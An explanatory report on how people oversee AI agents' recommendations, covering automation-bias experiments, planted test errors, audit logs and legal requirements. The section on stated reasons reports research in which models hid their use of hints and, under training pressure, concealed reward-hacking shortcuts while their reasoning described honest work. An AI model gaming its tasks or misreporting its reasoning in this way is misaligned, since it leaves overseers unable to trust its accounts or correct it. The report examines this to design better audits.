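Among those who answered first, confidence in their own initial answers fell even though those answers were no less accurate, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to question themselves instead of the AI. This would have been reasonable at first, since a resident who believes the AI is right 96% of the time should doubt their own judgment when the two disagree, and nobody told participants the correct answers as they went along.

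The trial compressed a breakdown into one sitting, always in the same order. Participants had no patient to examine, but a real fault might be subtler and a real clinician would be busier, so detection could have been either easier or harder than in practice.

The results may differ from those of the meal experiment because disagreements with the AI were easier to settle there. Someone who has noticed a bowl of pasta can look again and see that the AI missed it, while someone who replays a faint murmur may remain just as unsure. If this explanation is right, forcing should help an arbitrator more with checking the date on a letter than with judging whether a delay was reasonable. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, and nobody has tested the explanation directly.

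### Warning people about errors

A warning takes little effort to add, and Vicente and Matute (2026) tested several in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants sorted images of fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI was right on 50 of the 60 images but always wrong on one type of sample, in which the colours were split 60 to 40. The table shows how often people misclassified those samples while the AI advised them.

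| Participants | Message at the start | Errors with the message | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 students | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| The same experiment | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 29% |
| 198 people online | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% |
| 243 people online | The same general warning | 32% | 35% |

The general warning nearly halved the errors in one experiment but made no significant difference when Vicente and Matute repeated it. The repeat included a group who worked without AI and got 4% of these samples wrong. Warned participants made about eight times as many errors as that group.

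Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy. This advice is harmless, but the difference between 13% and 20% was not statistically significant.

Not knowing the error rate does not seem to be the main problem. In the student experiment, those who received no information about accuracy estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. The true figure was 17%, and both informed groups overestimated it by more. The uninformed group still followed more bad advice than either informed group. A signer may know that one draft in six is wrong without knowing which one. With a warning about the kind of case where the agents fail, such as contracts with several versions, the signer would at least know where to look, but these experiments did not include one.

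### A traffic light on each recommendation

A cue attached to each case can direct attention better than a general warning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a cue in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, to 72 physicians who had AI training. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

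Half the physicians also received a nudge, meaning a prompt that steers a choice without restricting it. It showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging those from three language models from different families. Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

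This result is promising, but the 7.6 points are an average over sound and faulty recommendations, so they do not measure how often physicians caught the faulty ones. Besides nudging physicians, the light gave them new evidence about the case by showing how three other models assessed the recommendation. The trial therefore tested automated checking as much as psychology.

The light may work less well outside the experiment. The researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than natural ones. Different language models often make the same mistakes, so some wrong recommendations would get a green light. A signer who saw green would probably check less carefully than one who saw no light.

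### When explanations help

An explanation can expose a flaw in a recommendation, but it can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A draft award that links its deadline to the contract clause meets this condition because the arbitrator can read the clause in a minute. Three paragraphs on why a delay was reasonable may not, because the arbitrator would have to search the site diaries to check them.

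The format of the AI's output matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, now an old model. The ranges in the table reflect whether the explanation was right or wrong.

| Output | Followed when the diagnosis was right | Followed when it was wrong |
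|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked and justified | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists becoming better at judging whether the AI was right. The table offers little support for this, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. They gained mainly by accepting more correct diagnoses, and GPT-4 itself was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. Because it was wrong on only four of those 20 cases, the 30% figure is imprecise.

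The result for ranked lists is more worrying because a list of alternatives seems to protect against fixing on one answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can seem to cover everything, so the reader stops looking for a sixth. A case file that lists the outcomes the agents considered could have the same effect on an arbitrator.

Explanations can also raise accuracy without making people better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Written explanations made people more accurate, but mostly because they followed the AI more often, whether or not it was right. The AI was right 75% of the time, so following it more often was enough to improve average accuracy.

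Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. When the two conclusions agreed, participants followed the AI's advice more, even though the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be correct. Seeing the conclusions conflict did not change participants' decisions. An office that displays "both agents agree" beside a recommendation should expect more approvals, but it should not assume that displaying a disagreement will make signers look more closely.

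Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, offer a reason for the mixed results. In their experiment with 200 people, those who found the AI more transparent adopted fewer of its mistakes, other things being equal. But they also considered it more competent and assigned it more of the responsibility, and both attitudes were associated with adopting more mistakes. The researchers randomised only the explanations, so the evidence that these attitudes cause errors is weaker. Still, the result fits the link Skitka found between offloading responsibility and following a faulty aid.

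### Planting errors in the queue

An office can test whether its own signers are checking, which published experiments can't show. It takes cases whose right outcome it knows, attaches wrong recommendations, and mixes them into the ordinary queue. The share of these cases that signers correct is an estimate of their catch rate. Airports do something similar when software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test.

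Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call these items canaries in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They suggest that a missed canary could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. An office could also test an agent with a canary, for example by asking it to summarise a deliberately deleted file and checking whether it reports that it can't.

Planting errors is a proven way to measure how often signers catch them, since most experiments on automation bias depend on it. It is also more reliable than asking signers how carefully they work, because 30 of the 48 participants in the heart-sound trial did not notice that the AI had failed.

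Measuring a signer's catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. Suppose an official who reviews 60 files a day gets one planted error daily and corrects 12 of 20 in a month. The estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. With 100 planted errors and 60 corrections, the range narrows to about 50–70%. An office should therefore pool results across its signers and avoid judging anyone on a single month.

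It is less certain that planted errors make people check more carefully. Planting errors makes them more common, and making targets more common helped in Wolfe's visual search experiments when people also received feedback. But if agents get 1% of cases wrong and the office plants errors in another 1%, errors are still rare, at about 2% of cases.

Planted errors may not resemble real ones. Staff who invent mistakes tend to invent noticeable ones, such as a wrong total, while the agents' worst mistake may be to leave out a document. The office can reduce this problem by reusing mistakes its agents have made and by removing a decisive document from some test files. Even then, it can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about.

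A signer could also raise their score by rejecting more drafts, so the office would need to include correct recommendations with known outcomes as well, to measure wrongful overrides. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers may reuse the data to evaluate performance, and that people may work to improve the measure instead of their judgment.

Unlike a projected weapon, which vanishes from the screen, a planted refusal of benefits could reach a claimant, so software must intercept every planted case after it is signed and correct the record. The method suits an office with thousands of similar files much better than arbitration, where an arbitrator may have only a few disputes and would expect real parties in each one. Arbitrators could practise on openly labelled test files instead, though they would probably read those with unusual care.

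### Does supervising a machine erode the skill it takes?

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" for operators who monitor automated industrial processes. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to step in when something goes wrong. But an operator who only watches loses skill through lack of practice, and also loses track of what the process is doing. When the automation fails, an out-of-practice operator has to solve an unusually difficult problem. Better automation makes this worse because failures are rarer, so the operator gets even less practice.

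The same could happen to an arbitrator who has signed AI drafts for ten years and may have priced few excavations from the original invoices in that time. A newly appointed arbitrator may never have priced one that way, and so may never have developed the skill.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that may become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) is an observational study of 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, during the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to detect these growths. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of growth, fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it.

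A fall of six percentage points matters to patients, but the study can't establish that AI caused it. The two periods involved different patients, and there were no comparison centres without AI, so changes in workload or patient mix could explain the fall. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse. The study is a good reason to watch for skill loss, but it is weak evidence of how large or lasting that loss is.

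Later evidence is mixed. After Vicente and Matute switched off their AI, people who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of the samples it had got wrong, compared with 6% for those who had never used it. Vicente and Matute interpret this as people inheriting the AI's bias. The effect took only a few minutes to develop, but the task was new to everyone, so participants had picked up a bad habit rather than lost an established skill.

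Mitchell and colleagues also cite a finding that people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity. This suggests they did less of the mental work while using the model, which is different from losing the ability to write without it.

The Kenyan clinicians, by contrast, seem to have learned from AI Consult, perhaps because they made each decision themselves and received a correction afterwards. A signer who only approves finished drafts gets neither the practice nor the correction. This suggests that how the work is divided matters more than whether AI is used, although no trial has compared the two arrangements over several years.

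### Friction, rotation and unaided practice

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and propose many remedies for developers and employers. Their position paper includes no original experiment, and the evidence for the remedies varies.

| Proposal | Tested? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Record a view before seeing the recommendation, or delay the recommendation | Yes | Helped with meals, but not with heart sounds or violence risk |
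| Let software check whatever needs no judgment | Yes, in medicine | Bar codes reduced several kinds of medication error |
| Enforce breaks | Yes, in watchkeeping | A half-hour break restored accuracy in Mackworth's clock test |
| Rotate people between assisted and unaided work | Yes, in a simulator | Improved detection of automation failures |
| Train people to evaluate AI output | Partly | Trained physicians still followed bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group |
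| Plant errors | Partly | Measures the catch rate, with an uncertain effect on later checking |
| Practise regularly without AI to preserve skill | No direct test | Plausible from Bainbridge's argument |
| Track review times and override rates | No direct test | Hard to interpret without known answers |
| Separate the signer from anyone who gains by approval, and drop output targets | No direct test | Plausible, and it removes an obvious reason to rush |

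The evidence for rotation is a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, which Mitchell and colleagues cite. Participants in a flight simulator monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks. Those who took over the engine task for ten minutes caught more automation failures after the automation resumed. This suggests that a period of manual work renews attention, but one experimental session is too short to test whether unaided work preserves expertise over a career.

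Software can automatically track how signers behave. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and for signers who disagree with the agents less over time. However, a signer might override fewer drafts because they are tired or because the agents have improved. An office can tell which only if it also has cases with known answers, so tracking works better alongside planted errors than in place of them.

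Mitchell and colleagues raise a further risk if developers use approvals to train the agents. A tired signer approves whatever is easy to skim. If training counts each approval as a success, the agents may learn to write confident, simplified summaries, which make the next signer less careful. This is a plausible mechanism, not an observed result. An office can still guard against it by not treating an unchecked approval as proof that a draft was right.

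The authors anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions across a long plan. This distinction is fair for busy coding agents but less convincing for an arbitrator who has five days to review one draft. The arbitrator could learn over time which parts of a draft tend to be wrong, if someone tells them when they have missed an error.

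Having signers decide cases without the agents' help takes a lot of staff time if it is only for practice. But an office that samples cases on which its agents agree already needs people to decide some files before they see the agents' answer. If it rotates that work among all its signers, each of them regularly practises on real evidence, and the office can use the same decisions to estimate the agents' error rate. When a signer's answer differs from the agents', a senior colleague can settle the case and explain the result, giving the signer the correction that ordinary approval never provides.

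## What should the audit trail record, and can it be believed?

A senior colleague who settles a disagreement between a signer and the agents needs to know what information each of them had. A claimant's lawyer may need to know the same thing a year later. *Auditable Agents* (2026) defines a record as sufficient if it lets others determine what happened, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. When agents have prepared the case, the record has to cover their work, the signer's work and the exchanges between them.

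### The record of one signed case

The table shows an invented entry for the subcontractor's $60,000 claim, in a system where the agents search the documents themselves. The crew struck rock on 28 April, and the contract gave the subcontractor seven days to report extra work.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question and rules | Did the subcontractor give notice by 5 May, and what is it owed? Clause 14, third version of the contract |
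| Models | Agents A and B, with the exact version and instructions of each |
| Searches | "Excavation" in the site diaries, "notice" in the email archive. Text messages not searched |
| Sources used | Clause 14, email of 3 May, letter of 12 May, invoices 31–38 |
| Sources discarded | Surveyor's report, which doubts the volume dug. Agent A's reason: "preliminary" |
| First answers | A: notice in time, award $60,000. B: notice late, award nothing |
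| Disagreement | Whether the email counted as notice. Not resolved, so escalated |
| Shown to the signer | A saved copy of the two-page summary, with $60,000 in the first line and no link to the surveyor's report |
| Time | File open for 34 minutes, contract for six, email for two. Letter not opened |
| Changes | Award reduced from $60,000 to $48,000 |
| Reason for agreeing on notice | The email gives the place and the extra depth, as clause 14 requires. An email after 5 May would have been too late |
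| Reason for overriding the amount | Invoices 37 and 38, for $12,000, concern a different trench |
| Not checked | Whether the contractor received the email |

The award would contain only the $48,000 and some brief reasoning. An auditor can also learn from the record that nobody searched the foreman's text messages and that the arbitrator was never shown the surveyor's doubts. The agents may never have considered the text messages, but software can record that they weren't searched by comparing the agents' searches with a list of everything available.

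*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, tool use and outputs, as well as the plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. Where several agents work together, it makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping their logs coherent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what to record each time one agent gives work to another: both agents' identities, the task, the permission used, the time, the outcome and a reference to the request that led to it. If the drafting agent had asked a search agent only for diaries and email, this record would show that its request left out the text messages.

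Some practical advice recommends recording much less. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, advises customers to log every oversight decision with the reviewer's identity, their rationale and the time. An auditor could not tell from that log whether the surveyor's report had been on the screen. But AWS also recommends that each approval request include the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and a history of the agent's actions. An office could easily save that request alongside the decision.

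### Why agreement needs a reason too

To save time, an office might ask for reasons only when a signer overrides the agents. Such a rule can still leave overrides unexplained, as *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) shows with felony sentencing in Virginia. For offenders with a low risk score, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended alternative punishment. Judges had to justify sentences outside the state's guidelines, but the state had widened the guidelines to cover both following the recommendation and ignoring it, so judges didn't have to give a reason for either choice.

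In 2024, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those they gave white defendants with the same risk score. The state's annual counts of compliance could not reveal this, and judges did not have to record their reasons in the files. Written reasons would have given an auditor something to examine in each case, though Lumbroso does not claim they would have narrowed the gap, since people can rationalise a decision as easily as justify it.

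Lumbroso proposes recording, with every consequential choice, the condition that would have reversed it. In the excavation entry, the finding on notice depends on the subcontractor having sent the email by 5 May. Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as an approval the signer would have given whatever the file contained. A signer who can't name any fact that would have changed their mind may have rubber-stamped the decision.

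Courts sometimes hold human judges to a similar standard. Lumbroso cites *Curtis v. Finneran* (1980), in which New Jersey's Supreme Court reversed a judgment because the trial judge had not explained how they estimated the award. The excavation entry would probably meet that standard because it names the two invoices behind the reduction.

At one minute per file, though, a signer with 60 files a day would spend an hour writing reasons, and would soon be pasting in the same sentence. An office could ask for full reasons only in escalated cases and in a random sample of the others, provided signers don't know in advance which files will be sampled.

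### Making the log tamper-evident

A hash is a short digital fingerprint that software calculates from a text. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing one character produces a completely different one. In a chained log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
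|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, agents recommend $60,000 | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:40, signer opens the contract | 7c1e | b094 |
| 3 | 11:15, signer approves $48,000 | b094 | 52fa |

Suppose someone later changes the first entry to $48,000 to hide the agents' mistake. Its hash is no longer 7c1e, but the second entry still contains 7c1e, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will notice. If the forger updates the second entry to match, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the hash recorded in the third entry.

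Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, or delete the last entry without breaking the chain. The office therefore needs to deposit the latest hash somewhere it does not control, for example with both parties to the dispute. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes depositing it in a public transparency log or a shared ledger, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes using a blockchain.

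Computer scientists were working on the integrity of audit logs by 1997, long before AI agents. Protecting a log adds little delay. In tests reported in *Auditable Agents*, software that checked each action before the agent carried it out added less than ten milliseconds and produced a tamper-evident record as a by-product.

An intact chain shows that nobody altered the entries after the deposit, but not that the entries were true or complete. The chain stays intact even if an agent logs that it read the surveyor's report when it did not, or never logs an action at all.

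A log's completeness depends largely on who writes it. Software that sits between the agent and its tools can record each search and each opened file without relying on the agent's account. It can also block any action it cannot record. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has also called for logs that agents cannot tamper with.

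### Do the stated reasons match what drove the answer?

Reasons are the least reliable part of the record, whether a person or an agent writes them. In the farm trial, only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent whose suggestions they had mostly followed. Agents can seem more open because many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, so an office might mistakenly file those steps as the explanation.

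Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes tests of whether a model's written reasoning is complete. Researchers added hints about the answer to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. In another test, researchers trained models on tasks that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the test they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. They often made up an argument for the wrong answer instead.

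Those models are now old, but Google has since found one way training can make the problem worse. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task, such as writing a program that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

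*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty made it mention them less.

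The run was not part of any production model, so the percentages do not describe Google's products. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An office could recreate the problem by training its agents to produce explanations that reviewers like.

But leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training openly available models with a common setting that discourages a model from drifting far from its original behaviour. With that setting, the model learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described actually solving the problem.

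The reasoning is still worth keeping, because at the end of Google's run the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. If an agent writes that it skipped the surveyor's report because the report complicated the answer, an auditor learns something important, but the auditor can conclude very little from the absence of such an admission.

### Rerunning the case with one fact changed

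An auditor can verify an agent's actions more easily than its reasons. The log can show which invoices the agent opened and which calculation it ran, regardless of the agent's own account. It can't show which of these affected the answer, but an office can investigate that by changing one input and rerunning the case.

Lumbroso proposes a test. Someone who took no part in the case reads only the record and predicts how a particular change to the brief would affect the outcome. The same version of the model is then run once on the original brief and once on the changed one, without seeing the record either time. The auditor compares the difference between the two runs with the prediction.

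| Change to the file | Prediction from the record | If the rerun contradicts the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The email is dated 13 May | Notice was late | The agent may not have relied on the date |
| The subcontractor has a different name | No change | The name may have influenced the agent |

An agent trained to write convincing reasons could do well on the first part, but the second would be harder to cheat on because the auditor chooses the change after the agent has written the record.

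One rerun proves little, because agents' answers vary, as Gemini's did when it reread the same company reports. Suppose an agent finds that notice was in time in nine of ten runs on the original file. If it reaches the same finding in eight of ten runs with the later email, the date has little effect on its answer, whatever its reasons were. If it reaches that finding in only one of the ten, the stated reason has passed a serious test.

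Lumbroso cautions that a mismatch should be investigated rather than treated as conclusive, since the rerun may lack context that the original had. A match shows that the record predicts the agent's choices, but not that the facts in it are right.

To test a case, the office needs the exact original brief and the same version of the model. The supplier may withdraw that version, so the office should test a sample of cases soon after sign-off, without waiting for a complaint. The method does not work on the arbitrator, who can't forget the case and read it afresh.

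### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, which include software for assessing claims to public benefits. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the current text.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Whoever supplies the system (the provider) | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
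| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | The organisation that uses the system (the deployer) | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. An office whose supplier runs the agents may control few of the logs, so its contract should specify which logs each party keeps.

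Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must identify the people who verified each result. For other high-risk systems, the article does not specifically require a record of what the signer saw, how long they took or why they agreed. A benefits office could probably comply without keeping most of the fields in the excavation entry.

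Six months may also be too short if a claimant appeals late. The Act requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, which is a good reason to keep the logs until the time for appeals has passed.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include benefit claims, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that installs a system in early 2027 could therefore have more than three years before the logging duties apply to it.

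One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised for the purpose, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

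The European and international standards for logging were both still drafts in June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which the European standards bodies circulated for comment in May, covers how to choose which events to log and how to store and protect the logs. It draws on the draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which defines common requirements and a shared structure for logged events. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international text supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act.

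*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reports that international rules already require end-to-end traceability for vehicle software, while agents in power grids, robotics and communication networks have no equivalent requirement. It calls for a single chain linking the user's request, the data retrieved, the human approval and the final action. It predicts that without a voluntary standard, the first general requirement will follow an accident.

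There is less evidence on what deployed agents actually record. The same work urges operators of power-grid agents to record more than lists of tool calls, which suggests that current logs lack detail, but it does not count how many systems record each field. An office buying an agent should ask to see the complete log of one finished case.

### What the log can measure

With these fields, an office can calculate how often signers override the agents and how long they take. Both figures are easy to misread.

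The override rate mixes good overrides with bad ones. With *p* as the agents' error rate, *d* as the catch rate and *f* as the wrongful override rate, and ignoring changes from one wrong answer to another, it equals

*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The log shows how many drafts the signers overrode, but not how many drafts were wrong, how many of those the signers corrected, or how many correct drafts they spoiled. Suppose that in January the agents get 80 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the signers correct 40 of them and spoil 20 correct drafts, for a total of 60 overrides. By June, overrides have fallen to 20. The agents may have improved, so that only 20 cases were wrong and the signers corrected 10 and spoiled 10. Or the agents may still get 80 wrong, while tired signers correct only 12 and spoil 8. The signers catch 50% of errors under the first explanation and 15% under the second, so planting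 known errors and counting how many they catch can distinguish the two.

Time spent per case is better evidence of neglect than of care. A fast reader needs about half an hour for a 30-page file of 12,000 words, so a signer who approves it after four minutes did not read it all. Approval after 40 minutes doesn't show that the signer read it, because they may have spent the time on something else.

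| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | A sudden change in signers' behaviour | It falls both when agents improve and when signers tire |
| Time per case | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the file | An open file may be unattended |
| Documents opened | Evidence that nobody looked at | A signer can open a document without taking it in |
| Reasons that repeat the draft | Explanations copied from the agents | A signer may agree after careful thought and reuse the wording |
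| Number of cases waiting | Pressure to rush | A short queue may mean that signers are already rushing |

A signer who handles the cases on which agents disagree should override far more often than an equally careful colleague who handles the others. An office should therefore compare signers' override rates only on similar cases. It should also count changes to the outcome separately from changes to the wording, because otherwise a signer could raise their override rate by making trivial edits.

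### Privacy and the surveillance of signers

A log detailed enough to reconstruct a benefits decision will contain the claimant's medical and financial history, perhaps several times. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that this makes a complete log a valuable target for thieves, and recommends encrypting individual fields, restricting access to specific purposes and managing how long data are kept.

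Deletion conflicts with the hash chain, because removing a claimant's diagnosis from an old entry changes the entry's hash. The office can avoid this by storing personal data separately and putting only a hash of the data in the chain, so that it can delete the data and leave the chain intact. An outsider could still work out a short item such as a date of birth by hashing every possible date, so the software should add a long random number to the data before hashing it, and delete the number when it deletes the data. This precaution matters even more on a public blockchain, where nobody can remove an entry.

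The log also records the signer's working day, minute by minute. Mitchell and colleagues warned that managers may reuse such data to judge performance. Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It does not require the workers' consent or limit what managers do with the logs, although other employment and data protection law may.

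An office can keep most of the benefit while intruding less on signers. Managers can see figures for the whole team, while auditors open a named signer's record only to investigate a particular case. The log can record that a document was open without capturing keystrokes or video, since those would reveal much more about the signer than about the decision.

Restraint should also make the reasons more honest. Lumbroso cites research that distinguishes people who must justify a decision afterwards to an audience whose wishes they know from people who expect, before deciding, to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The first group has more reason to write what the audience wants to hear. Signers should therefore record their reasons as they decide, for an auditor who has no stake in the override rate.

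## What does the law require of the signer, and who answers for a signed mistake?

Suppose a benefits claimant learns from the log that an official approved the refusal of a 30-page claim after four minutes. The claimant may want to argue that no human really decided the claim. Whether that argument has legal force depends on the country and the type of decision. The main laws are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the EU's AI Act and, for health insurance, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act.

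| Law | What it asks of the human | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Enough involvement that the decision is not solely automated | In force since 2018 |
| UK Act, section 80 | "Meaningful" involvement in taking the decision | Fully in force since 5 February 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent oversight of high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
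| California's Act | A clinician's own decision on whether care is medically necessary | In force since January 2025 |

### When does a signed decision still count as automated?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the loss of a benefit. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person has explicitly agreed to it.

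Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a decision can still count as solely automated if an employee only clicks "approve". Guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 says that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Amsterdam's appeal court took a similar view in 2023, in a case about several drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court treated the decisions as automated because Uber had not shown that the review was much more than symbolic.

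The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. SCHUFA could, but it would have had no duty to do so if the court had accepted its argument.

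Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the ruling as covering cases where the person making the final decision has real power to decide otherwise. On that reading, if an office buys its case files from an outside supplier and its officials follow the supplier's recommendations almost without exception, a court could find that the supplier's software made the decisions.

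The ruling does not define how much reliance is too much. A low override rate can't show whether signers rely too heavily on the agents, since the agents may simply be accurate. An office could defend itself better with evidence that its signers catch errors planted to test them.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make the contract exception easier for companies to use. The article still has force, however. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a restriction and links it to an €825 million fine on Uber.

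### The British test of meaningful involvement

The new Act replaces the UK's own copy of Article 22 and defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, whether a particular kind of involvement counts as meaningful.

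Failing the test has milder consequences than before. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Act keeps the old prohibition only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, an organisation can leave out the human if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

If an official's approval counts as meaningful, these safeguards no longer apply, because the decision is not solely automated. A claimant whose file an official looked at for eight minutes could therefore have fewer rights under this part of the law than one whose file nobody looked at, though the ordinary routes of appeal would remain. EPIC, an American privacy group, raised a related concern when it told the UK regulator that the draft guidance dealt with an "extremely narrow" area.

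For human involvement to count under the draft guidance, a trained person with the power to alter the decision must review it in every case before it takes effect, according to Burges Salmon, another law firm. Spot checks are not enough. Inside Privacy reports that the regulator has already found some employers describing recruitment tools as "decision-support" when there was often no meaningful human involvement.

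The final version of the guidance is late. The consultation closed in May 2026, but the regulator (the Information Commission since 30 September) still called the guidance "forthcoming" in a 13 November report, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026). The law firm Edwin Coe expects a statutory code to follow.

The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome. An officer who never used that opportunity would still meet the test for the intelligence services, but probably not the one for a benefits office.

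### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing a high-risk system between its provider, which supplies it, and its deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

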